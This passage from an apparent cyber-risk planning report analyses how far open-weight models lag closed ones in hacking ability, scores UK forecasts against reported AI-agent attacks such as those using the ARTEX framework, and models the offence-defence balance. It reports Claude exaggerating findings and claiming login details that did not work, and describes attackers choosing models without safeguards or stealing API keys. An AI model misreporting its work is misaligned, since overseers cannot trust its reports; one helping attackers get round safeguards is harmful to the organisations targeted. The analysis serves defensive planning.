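These tests also give a first answer to AISI's question about large jumps. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its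 own, as Mythos Preview could.

Open-weight developers therefore seem to have reproduced much of the spring jump in about the usual time. The first success came early, but reliable performance took longer. One jump is weak evidence of how hard the next will be to copy.

The individual comparisons are also rough. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the counts behind AISI's December result. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With only ten attempts each, the true success rate on the first range could be about 9% to 61% for Kimi and about 4% to 51% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is clearly better, the lag is longer than five months.

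Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 are also a reason for some caution. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the measure is generous because it counts a scenario as completed even if the model succeeded only once.

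Planners should not use the lag in general ability, which is easier to find in the news, in place of the lag in hacking. Epoch AI put the general lag at an average of four months for January to May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on another general index when its weights came out. With a 64-day lag, there would have been an open-weight equivalent of Astra by 6 November 2026. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, failed to take over Zero Energy in AISI's test. The general lag can also overstate the hacking lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general ability and only four months behind in hacking.

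### From a lag to a date

Counted from the releases of GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November), the two ranges of lag give these dates for open-weight models of similar hacking ability:

| Lag | Equivalent of GPT-6 Astra | Equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 | March to June 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months | March to July 2027 | May to September 2027 |

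The later measurements put GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about five to seven months behind closed models. The same lag would put an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between February and April 2027. January looks early, since the best open-weight model tested in December was comparable to a closed model from June. According to Martin, the NCSC's published view is that the capabilities of current closed frontier models are likely to become available in open-weight models in 2027, which is consistent with the whole table.

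A yearly risk review can come too late to act on these dates. A company that reviews its risks every August finished its 2026 review before GPT-6 Astra's release. Its next review, in August 2027, will come after the last date in either range for Astra, so the company would not have discussed the model while it still had time to prepare.

How often this happens depends on the lag. If a yearly review falls at a random point relative to a model's release, the chance that it takes place before the open-weight equivalent appears is

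P = L / 12

where L is the lag in months. The chance is 33% for a lag of four months, 58% for seven and 83% for ten. A review every three months would always fall within the period, even with the shortest lag. It need not be a full risk review, since checking the latest open-weight results against the plan might take an afternoon.

Suppose a hospital buys network equipment on 1 December 2026 and keeps it for three years. If an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra appears in early January 2027, attackers will have it for about 35 of those 36 months. If it appears in early July, they will have it for about 29. Whichever estimate of the lag is right, the hospital should choose equipment that can withstand attackers with Astra's ability. The estimate matters much more for work planned for the next six months, such as deciding whether to remove an old server from the internet before or after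 the spring.

The lag also connects to the time horizons used earlier. If the closed frontier's horizon doubles every d months, the best open-weight model's horizon is

H_open = H_closed × 2^(−L/d)

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, open-weight models that lag the best closed models by four months can complete tasks about 46% as long, and those that lag by seven months can complete tasks about 26% as long. For a given lag, faster progress widens the difference in ability without giving defenders more time.

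A planner who is mainly worried about criminals with open-weight models can add the lag to any forecast for closed models. For the company that wanted to divide its network before models reached a horizon of 160 hours, the forecast dates ranged from March 2028 to October 2029. Adding a lag of 4 to 7 months changes that range to July 2028 to May 2030. The company can't count on those extra months if the attacker has a stolen model or a state's help.

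### Reasons the lag could grow

Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, so a shortage of chips there could slow them down. In June 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, the founder of SecurityPal AI told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). The United States has since tightened its chip restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

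The rule cannot affect weights that are already public, and developers have probably begun work on the models they will release early in 2027. The rule is therefore a weak reason to expect a longer lag for GPT-6 Astra and a stronger one for models released after it. It could also lengthen the lag by making releases less frequent, because the best open model falls another day behind each day until a better one appears or closed models stop improving. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its weights came out.

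American companies also publish weights, which limits how much chip controls can achieve. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in general ability when it was released on 1 December. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, the lag in general ability might therefore settle at around six months, although Ergo could be further behind in hacking.

Limits on copying could also delay attackers. Developers can use a technique called distillation to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A White House memorandum of April 2026 accused foreign companies of doing this without permission, and argued that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. A closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from. If this explanation is right, Astra's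 higher refusal rate would delay developers who try to copy it.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes the memorandum and offers the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability also counts against the explanation, at least for Z.ai. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a computer can mark, doesn't require outputs from another developer's models.

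Developers may also hold abilities back. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This may partly explain why the model is further behind in hacking than in general ability. The reduction did not make the model harmless, since AISI still found it comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated networks, and the model refused none of AISI's tasks. Users may also be able to train some of the missing ability back in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged before releasing GLM-5.3 that it would have no control over how people modified or used the weights.

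### Reasons attackers could catch up sooner

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI used other providers for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

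Low prices help an attacker who can tolerate many failures or who wants to attack a thousand small companies at once, but they do not help with a step that the model cannot do at all. V4-Pro, though cheap, got less far through The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5. Falling costs will therefore probably do more to increase the number of victims of attacks that models can already carry out than to speed up the arrival of new abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in AISI's December test cost about $42 each, a price that would already deter few criminals.

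Better tools around a weaker model could shorten the lag more directly. Booz Allen argues that tests of a model alone understate the risk, because an attacker uses it with software that plans the work, runs other programs and keeps track of results. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its system of agents was outperforming Mythos in several tests. Both companies sell security services, and neither claim shows how many months better tools would take off the lag. The same tools would also improve the closed models. But an attacker's success depends on whether the model and tools together can get into the target, so an estimate of the lag based on tests with basic tools may be too long.

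An attacker also doesn't need a model equal to Astra for every target. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. In July 2026, Kimi K3 could already take over The Last Ones network, though only once in ten attempts, so a company whose network is as weakly defended can no longer count on a lag.

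## Checking threat forecasts against recorded attacks

Planners can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate roughly the date by which attackers could have an ability, but not how much they will use it. The British government has published forecasts of AI's effect on cyberattacks since January 2024, and the older ones can now be compared with events. The comparison helps planners decide how far to trust the newest forecasts, which run to 2028.

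### Official forecasts from 2024 to 2026

British intelligence assessments use a fixed set of phrases for probability, each covering a set range. The government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains this scale, called the probability yardstick.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
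| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Realistic possibility" means slightly less than an even chance, but it is easy to misread as a warning that something will probably happen. Readers can also underestimate the chance of an event labelled "unlikely", since about three in ten events with that label should happen.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. The agency expected the clearest gains in social engineering (tricking people into giving away passwords or access) and little or no gain in lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. All these forecasts assumed no major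 breakthrough in AI during the period.

In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit vulnerabilities. It judged that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027 and were highly likely to reach a wider range of states and criminals. But it considered "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely by 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved.

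In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. It said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This warning sounds much more urgent than the 2025 assessment, but it is harder to check because there is no obvious test for a "fundamental" transformation.

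The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from autumn 2026, extends the agency's projections to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two forecasts that the agency published on 3 November. The agency considers it highly likely that, by 2028, at least one ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. The agency also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028.

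At the launch, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. The yardstick doesn't include that phrase, so a planner can't tell whether he meant 40% or 90%.

### Attacks with a reported use of AI

Most of the recent cases involve ARTEX, free software that connects an AI model to hacking tools. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August. They set a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents carry out the attack with little further human input. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version are still available.

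| Date | Target | AI's reported part | Who reported it | Confidence in AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 30 companies and government agencies | Claude did 80–90% of the work | Anthropic | Medium |
| By mid-August 2026 | Government bodies in an Asian country | Autonomous AI, with few details | Reports that Booz Allen mentions | Low |
| August to November 2026 | South Korean financial institutions | Attackers used ARTEX | FBI | High |
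| By November 2026 | Customers of the software company ConnectWise | Attackers used ARTEX | FBI and Microsoft | High |
| 22 October 2026 | European Commission | An "AI-generated cyber campaign" | The Commission | Fairly high |
| 26 November 2026 | UK Department for Work and Pensions | "Enabled" by AI tools | British ministers | Low to medium |

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is not in the table because no criminal or state directed it.

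Anthropic described the first case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group broke into a small number of its targets. People chose the targets and made about four to six important decisions in each campaign. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. Beaumont also noted that the attackers used ordinary tools that existing defences could detect.

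Anthropic knew the most about what its model did, but it had a commercial interest in the story, and outsiders could check very little of its account. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, since an agent can do most of the routine work while people make the decisions the attack depends on. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

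The evidence for the ARTEX cases is better because several organisations investigated them independently. In South Korea, the attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, and that Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise attack on Chinese state-backed hackers. Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal the keys that customers use to access AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

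The scale of the ConnectWise attack is less certain. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI reported that the attack involved "access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The copy published six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers only to "attempted sign-ins", a much weaker claim because an attempted sign-in can fail. Unless the FBI clarifies the figure, it is safer to treat it as the number of accounts that the attackers tried to enter.

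The European Commission confirmed that its attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but did not name it. Politico reported that the EU institutions' security team had identified the tool as ARTEX (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days, though the Commission took some services offline as a precaution. On 19 November, its spokesperson knew of no data breach affecting staff broadly. News emerged five days later that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, a Commission training site (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*).

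That sequence is a reason for caution about early statements on the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, then said in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street kept to the weaker claim. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) points out that the government did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or run the attack itself, or which agency had made the assessment.

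Speed alone is weak evidence of an AI agent, because ordinary automated tools are fast too. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) also lists rapid changes to failed requests and use of newly discovered credentials as signs of an AI agent. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI, not software that is cleverer than people.) These signs are more useful than speed, since a simple script repeats its instructions whether or not they work. If British investigators found similar behaviour, confidence in the AI claim should rise.

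Canada made a similar claim about a breach of its export-permit system, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Coincidences can also create false cases. The FBI published its ARTEX alert during a week of failures at Microsoft 365, US air traffic control and several large banks. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) notes that officials had not linked any of these outages to ARTEX or to any cyberattack.

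### Scoring the older forecasts

The NCSC's 2024 assessment was largely accurate about methods and timing. Attackers mostly improved familiar techniques, and there was no well-documented attack run largely by AI before 2025. Its forecast for lateral movement looks too low, because Anthropic reported that Claude moved through victims' networks in September 2025, four months before the forecast period ended. This is only one case, and the evidence for it is Anthropic's own account.

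Its most confident forecast was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. This forecast cannot be scored properly because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The 2025 assessment has more forecasts that events can test.

| Forecast to 2027 | NCSC's phrase | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase attacks on unpatched systems | Almost certain | Probably right, but no published count isolates such systems |
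| AI-enabled hacking will spread to more states and criminals | Highly likely | Right |
| AI will improve existing methods instead of creating new ones | Highly likely | Right so far |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences do not keep up | Realistic possibility | Too vague to score |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will develop | Unlikely | No confirmed real case, but several that come close |

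Recorded attacks meet the last forecast's three conditions to different degrees. They are close to fully automated. In November the FBI described ARTEX as needing "minimal human interaction" after someone sets the goal, and in December it wrote of a shift towards "largely automated" attacks, which implies that people still do some of the work. Attacks are also close to end-to-end, since ARTEX automates several phases from first reconnaissance to data theft.

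The evidence that the attacks are advanced is much weaker. The NCSC said on 24 November that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the AI tools gave typical attackers no new capabilities (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The ConnectWise attack is the best candidate for an advanced one, because it used one supplier to reach many customers. But state hackers are skilled, and the presence of ARTEX does not show how much of the attack ran without them.

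Tests come closer to meeting all three conditions than real attacks do. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network without human guidance, although it started with access to the internal network and faced no defenders. The 2025 judgement had nearly failed within 19 months if "development" of such attacks includes a laboratory demonstration, but it still stands if the word means attacks on real victims. Even then, it may soon fail if "to 2027" includes the whole of that year, because an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra could arrive between February and April.

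The expectation that skilled people would remain involved has held up least well. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. This does not strictly contradict the NCSC, which was writing about advanced attacks. But a planner who took the 2025 assessment to mean that attacks would stay at human speed until 2027 would have been wrong by autumn 2026, because some ARTEX attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

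If an event the NCSC called "unlikely" happened, that would not by itself make the agency a poor forecaster, since the term allows a chance of about 30%. Its good results on "almost certain" forecasts are also limited evidence of skill, because many of them made the easy prediction that existing trends would continue. For decisions about 2028, the direction of the NCSC's forecasts seems dependable, but judging by its 2025 record, automation may arrive earlier than the agency expects.

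The Five Eyes statement has been fairly accurate about timing. Within six months, attackers were using AI agents against banks and governments on several continents, and software makers were issuing patches at record rates. Whether these changes amount to a fundamental transformation is subjective.

### Incident counts before and after September 2026

Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (22 September 2026) that the record patching since June had come without a comparable rise in attacks. This looked like good evidence against the more alarming forecasts, and official counts seem to support Martin's observation. Constantin gives the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026, and the other rows come from the agency's two previous annual reviews.

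| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in one year and fell by 61% in the next. Models' hacking ability rose in both years, so something else must have changed the count. For example, one flaw in popular software can cause many incidents at once, and victims may become more or less willing to ask for help. Swings this large could hide a substantial effect of AI in either direction.

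Other counts may measure something different. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports Horne's figure for attacks on critical infrastructure in early 2026 that were linked to hostile states. That figure is more than twice the NCSC's count of nationally significant incidents for the whole year to August. Both figures can be right only if most of those attacks fell below the threshold for national significance, so it would be a mistake to put them in the same series.

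The annual count also ended too early, on 31 August, within two months of ARTEX's release. On 3 November, Martin wrote that experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors.

AI-assisted attacks can increase without any increase in the total number of attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a month, and the number that use AI rises from 5 to 25. AI-assisted attacks have increased fivefold, but the total is still 100. Victims might still be worse off if the AI-assisted attacks are faster. The NCSC's statement alone is not enough to determine whether AI has added to the total or replaced older tools.

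The number of patches is also a poor guide to how many attacks to expect. When a software maker uses AI to find a flaw and its customers install the fix promptly, attackers lose an opportunity. A record number of patches may mean that defenders are fixing flaws before attackers can use them, which would reduce attacks, or that organisations have more patches than they can install, which would increase attacks.

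### Why attacks lagged behind capability

Separating the possible explanations is easier with a simple formula for the number of incidents that the public hears about in a given quarter:

reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share detected × share reported in time

Suppose attempted attacks triple because AI makes them easier, but the success rate halves because many of the new attempts are crude. If the share of successful attacks that victims report within the quarter also falls to two-thirds of its previous level, the number of reported incidents stays the same (3 × ½ × ⅔ = 1).

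Attackers take time to adopt a new ability, and victims take time to report attacks. On 22 October the European Commission detected an attack against it, which it confirmed 28 days later. Anthropic took about two months to publish its 2025 case. A count made in September is therefore a poor measure of attacks in August.

The delay in adoption seems to fit the open-weight lag, though probably partly by coincidence. Mythos Preview first took over a simulated company network in April 2026, and adding the lag of four to seven months gives August to November, when AI-assisted attacks rose. But the most common models in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled were from DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, and DeepSeek did not have the best open-weight model at hacking in AISI's July tests. Attackers may have been waiting more for convenient software than for a better model.

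If so, the attacks could become more capable without any new tool. ARTEX also works with GLM and Kimi models, whose newest versions are much closer to the best closed models, so an attacker would only have to switch to one of these.

Poor detection is a weak explanation for the small number of crude attacks on record, but a better one for the absence of advanced attacks. The NCSC and the FBI both say the current tools are noisy, so defenders should notice many of the attacks, although the FBI also warns that ARTEX can finish before they have time to respond. Recognising that an attack used AI is harder. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in the traffic it sends, which makes careless users easy to count, but attackers who remove such traces or build their own tools will be missing from the figures.

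**Simple methods still work.** In the NCSC's latest review, 88% of incidents in large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. An attacker who can get in with a stolen password gains little from a model that can find a zero-day. This probably explains much of the gap between test results and real attacks. It also suggests that AI's first effect is to make familiar attacks easier and more numerous, as the NCSC has described since September. Attackers would have more need for zero-days if potential victims fixed their simpler weaknesses.

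Safeguards on closed AI models may explain the lack of advanced attacks better than they explain the total number of attacks. The FBI says attackers choose DeepSeek's models partly because they lack visible safeguards, and also because of their low price and adequate ability. That is some evidence that safeguards on closed models keep attackers away from the strongest systems. It does not show that safeguards prevent attacks, because these attackers used other models instead. Safeguards also don't keep everyone out. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers of access to AI models, and the thefts that Amazon uncovered had the same purpose.

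The threat may be overstated, because AI developers and security companies can profit from alarm, and a victim may prefer to blame a sophisticated new weapon rather than an old unpatched server. The evidence in the Department for Work and Pensions case is weak and should be treated as weak until the investigation publishes more. But the ARTEX attacks have real victims, and police, cloud companies and security researchers have reported on them separately. After November 2026 it is hard to argue that criminals do not use AI agents, though it is still reasonable to doubt that AI has given most of them new abilities.

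On present evidence, delay and the continued success of simple methods explain most of the gap between laboratory tests and real attacks. It matters which is more important, because only delay gives reason to expect that real attacks will soon look more like the tests.

### What to record each quarter

An organisation can track the differences with a short record, using its own logs and published cases.

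| What to record | How to interpret a change |
|---|---|
| Attempted attacks on internet-facing systems, and the share that look like AI agents | More attempts without more break-ins suggest that defences are working or that the attempts are crude |
| How each successful attack began | A rising share of zero-days suggests that AI is adding new abilities, while a steady share of stolen passwords suggests that simple methods still suffice |
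| Days from break-in to detection, and from detection to public disclosure | Longer times mean that recent quarters look safer than they were |
| Break-ins found only through a later search or a warning from outside | A rising share points to poor detection |
| The AI model behind each published attack | A move to closed models suggests that safeguards are failing, and a move to stronger open-weight models suggests that attackers are catching up |
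| Who blamed AI, on what evidence, and whether later findings agreed | Frequent retractions suggest that officials or companies are overstating the threat |

The record should list attacks by the date they began, and the planner should update the entries for past quarters as new cases emerge. Otherwise, late reporting will make attacks seem to have happened later than they did. For example, the Commission's attack belongs in October, although the public learned of it in November.

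Writing down predictions before the results arrive also helps. If delay is the main explanation, attacks using new vulnerabilities or rapid takeovers of well-defended networks should become more common in the months after an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra appears. If that model arrives in spring 2027 and most break-ins a year later still begin with stolen passwords and old flaws, the explanation based on simple methods becomes more likely. The test for the NCSC's 2028 forecast should also be written down in advance, because "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that consults a model while it runs or malware that a model helped to write. The forecast would be much easier to fulfil under the second meaning.

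Few organisations have enough incidents to see a trend on their own. If a hospital group averages four serious incidents a quarter and the underlying rate stays the same, it will still have eight or more in about one quarter in twenty by chance. A doubling in one quarter is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The group would learn more by combining its records with those of other hospitals, provided they all agree on what counts as an incident and what evidence is enough to attribute one to AI.

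## Weighing attackers' gains against defenders'

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, write fixes and review records of suspicious activity. Researchers call the comparison between the two sides the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains in terms of how much each side has to invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that anyone can define a single balance for all of computer security, and argues that the aim should be to shift the balance towards defence wherever it stands now. Planners would benefit more from knowing which defensive tasks AI speeds up, and which remain as slow as before, than from a single overall measure.

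### Why attackers may gain more

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, published a blog post called "One does not simply defend agentically". According to Martin, Chismon argues that attackers can hand work to AI agents more freely than defenders can.

Attackers can easily tell when they have succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its owner. An agent can keep trying until it gets that signal. Defenders often have no such signal. A month without a break-in may mean that the new firewall rules are good, that nobody attacked, or that nobody has noticed the intruder yet.

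Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, but defenders work on systems that other people are using. A patch can cut off the remote access that staff rely on, and a new firewall rule can break a business service. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of the speed an agent offers.

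This argument is convincing for changes to live systems but weaker for other defensive work. A software maker can test a fix on a copy of its program and get clear feedback on whether the demonstration attack still works and whether the program still passes its other tests. An agent that only reads security logs may miss an intruder, but it cannot take down a network by misreading a log.

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC's framework lists five criteria for assessing an automated action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a hospital might let an agent disconnect a single office laptop at night, because a technician can reconnect it in the morning. It would not let the same agent rewrite the rules for the network that carries patient monitoring data.

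The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. In a post about the system, quoted by The Record, the agency warned of an "increasing" risk that the advantage would shift towards attackers. Chismon says nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and advises organisations to keep improving their security by ordinary means for now.

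### Why defenders may still win

A software maker has the source code and can search it for flaws before any customer runs the program. Attackers can never use a flaw that is removed at that stage. AI also helps defenders with tasks other than searching code. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists better threat detection as well as hardening systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview helped staff at one bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

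The best-known theoretical case for optimism comes from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 article *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, which examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For software flaws, they argued that growing investment may favour attackers at first and defenders later.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share q of them, and the defender fixes everything it finds on every system. On average, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

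100 × q × (1 − q)

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10% of them, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. When each finds half, the attacker has 25. At 90% the number is back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has missed. The number falls once both search thoroughly, because the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

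The result depends on several assumptions:

- The number of flaws is limited, and new code does not add them as fast as defenders remove them.
- Both sides increase their efforts together.
- Defenders fix what they find, and users install the fixes.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* questions whether companies will invest in defence. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gains. The pattern also doesn't apply to every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between technologies, with missiles, for example, likely to favour the attacker.

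Results from the web browser Firefox hint at how far along this curve defenders are. Its maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 that Mozilla rated high severity. Each stronger model has found serious flaws that earlier searches missed, even though experts have examined Firefox for decades. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added after the first search, so these numbers don't show how many flaws remain, but they give no sign yet that defenders are running out.

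### Why installation matters as much as discovery

A fix protects only the systems that install it. Suppose defenders find a share d of the flaws before attackers do, and a share u of systems install the fixes. If each flaw on each system counts as one opportunity for an attacker, the share that stays open is

1 − d × u

With d = 0.9 and u = 0.6, 46% of the opportunities stay open. These figures are invented, but they show how much slow installation can reduce the benefit of a good search. If defenders found every flaw, 40% of the opportunities would still remain. If they found 90% but installation rose from 60% to 90%, only 19% would remain. The formula weights the two shares equally, so the lower one offers more room for improvement.

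The formula assumes that d and u are independent, which is probably not quite true. Browsers usually update themselves, while old hospital equipment may go years without a fix. Fewer than 46% of the opportunities stay open if most of the flaws defenders find are in browsers, and more than 46% if most are in old equipment.

Slow installation also weakens Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. The table repeats the calculation for a program with 100 flaws and shows how many of them the attacker can use on an average system.

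| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if every system installs the fixes | Usable flaws if 60% of systems do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 30% | 21 | 25 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 70% | 21 | 41 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 |

If 60% of systems install the fixes, the attacker's gains level off but hardly fall. If half or fewer do, they never fall, so the later phase that favours defenders never arrives. An organisation that installs fixes promptly can still reach that phase on its own systems, whatever the installation rate elsewhere.

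Publishing a fix can even increase the danger during the patch gap, when attackers can use it to build an exploit. Suppose attackers learn of every flaw that defenders publish, and would have found a share a of all flaws without that help. Publication then reduces the number of usable opportunities only if

a > 1 − u

If 60% of users have installed the fixes, publishing the flaws makes the average system safer only if attackers could have found more than 40% of them on their own. If attackers could have found less than that, publication leaves the average system worse off until more users install the fixes. As open-weight models improve, attackers will find a larger share without help, which will strengthen the case for finding and publishing flaws first.

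### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners, which build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on, received access to Mythos Preview to search their own code for vulnerabilities. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 rated high or critical. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws of all severities and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

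Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the open-source search is the only part of Glasswing that outsiders can measure, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing what they found.

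OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, began in May 2026. On 5 November, OpenAI released the programme's most capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. In OpenAI's own tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools.

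The Linux result measures exploitation more than discovery. A defender with thousands of flaws to fix can use working exploits to decide which to fix first. GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known Firefox flaws were more serious than Mozilla had thought. An attacker would find the same information just as useful.

Google's CodeMender looks for flaws and writes fixes. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months.

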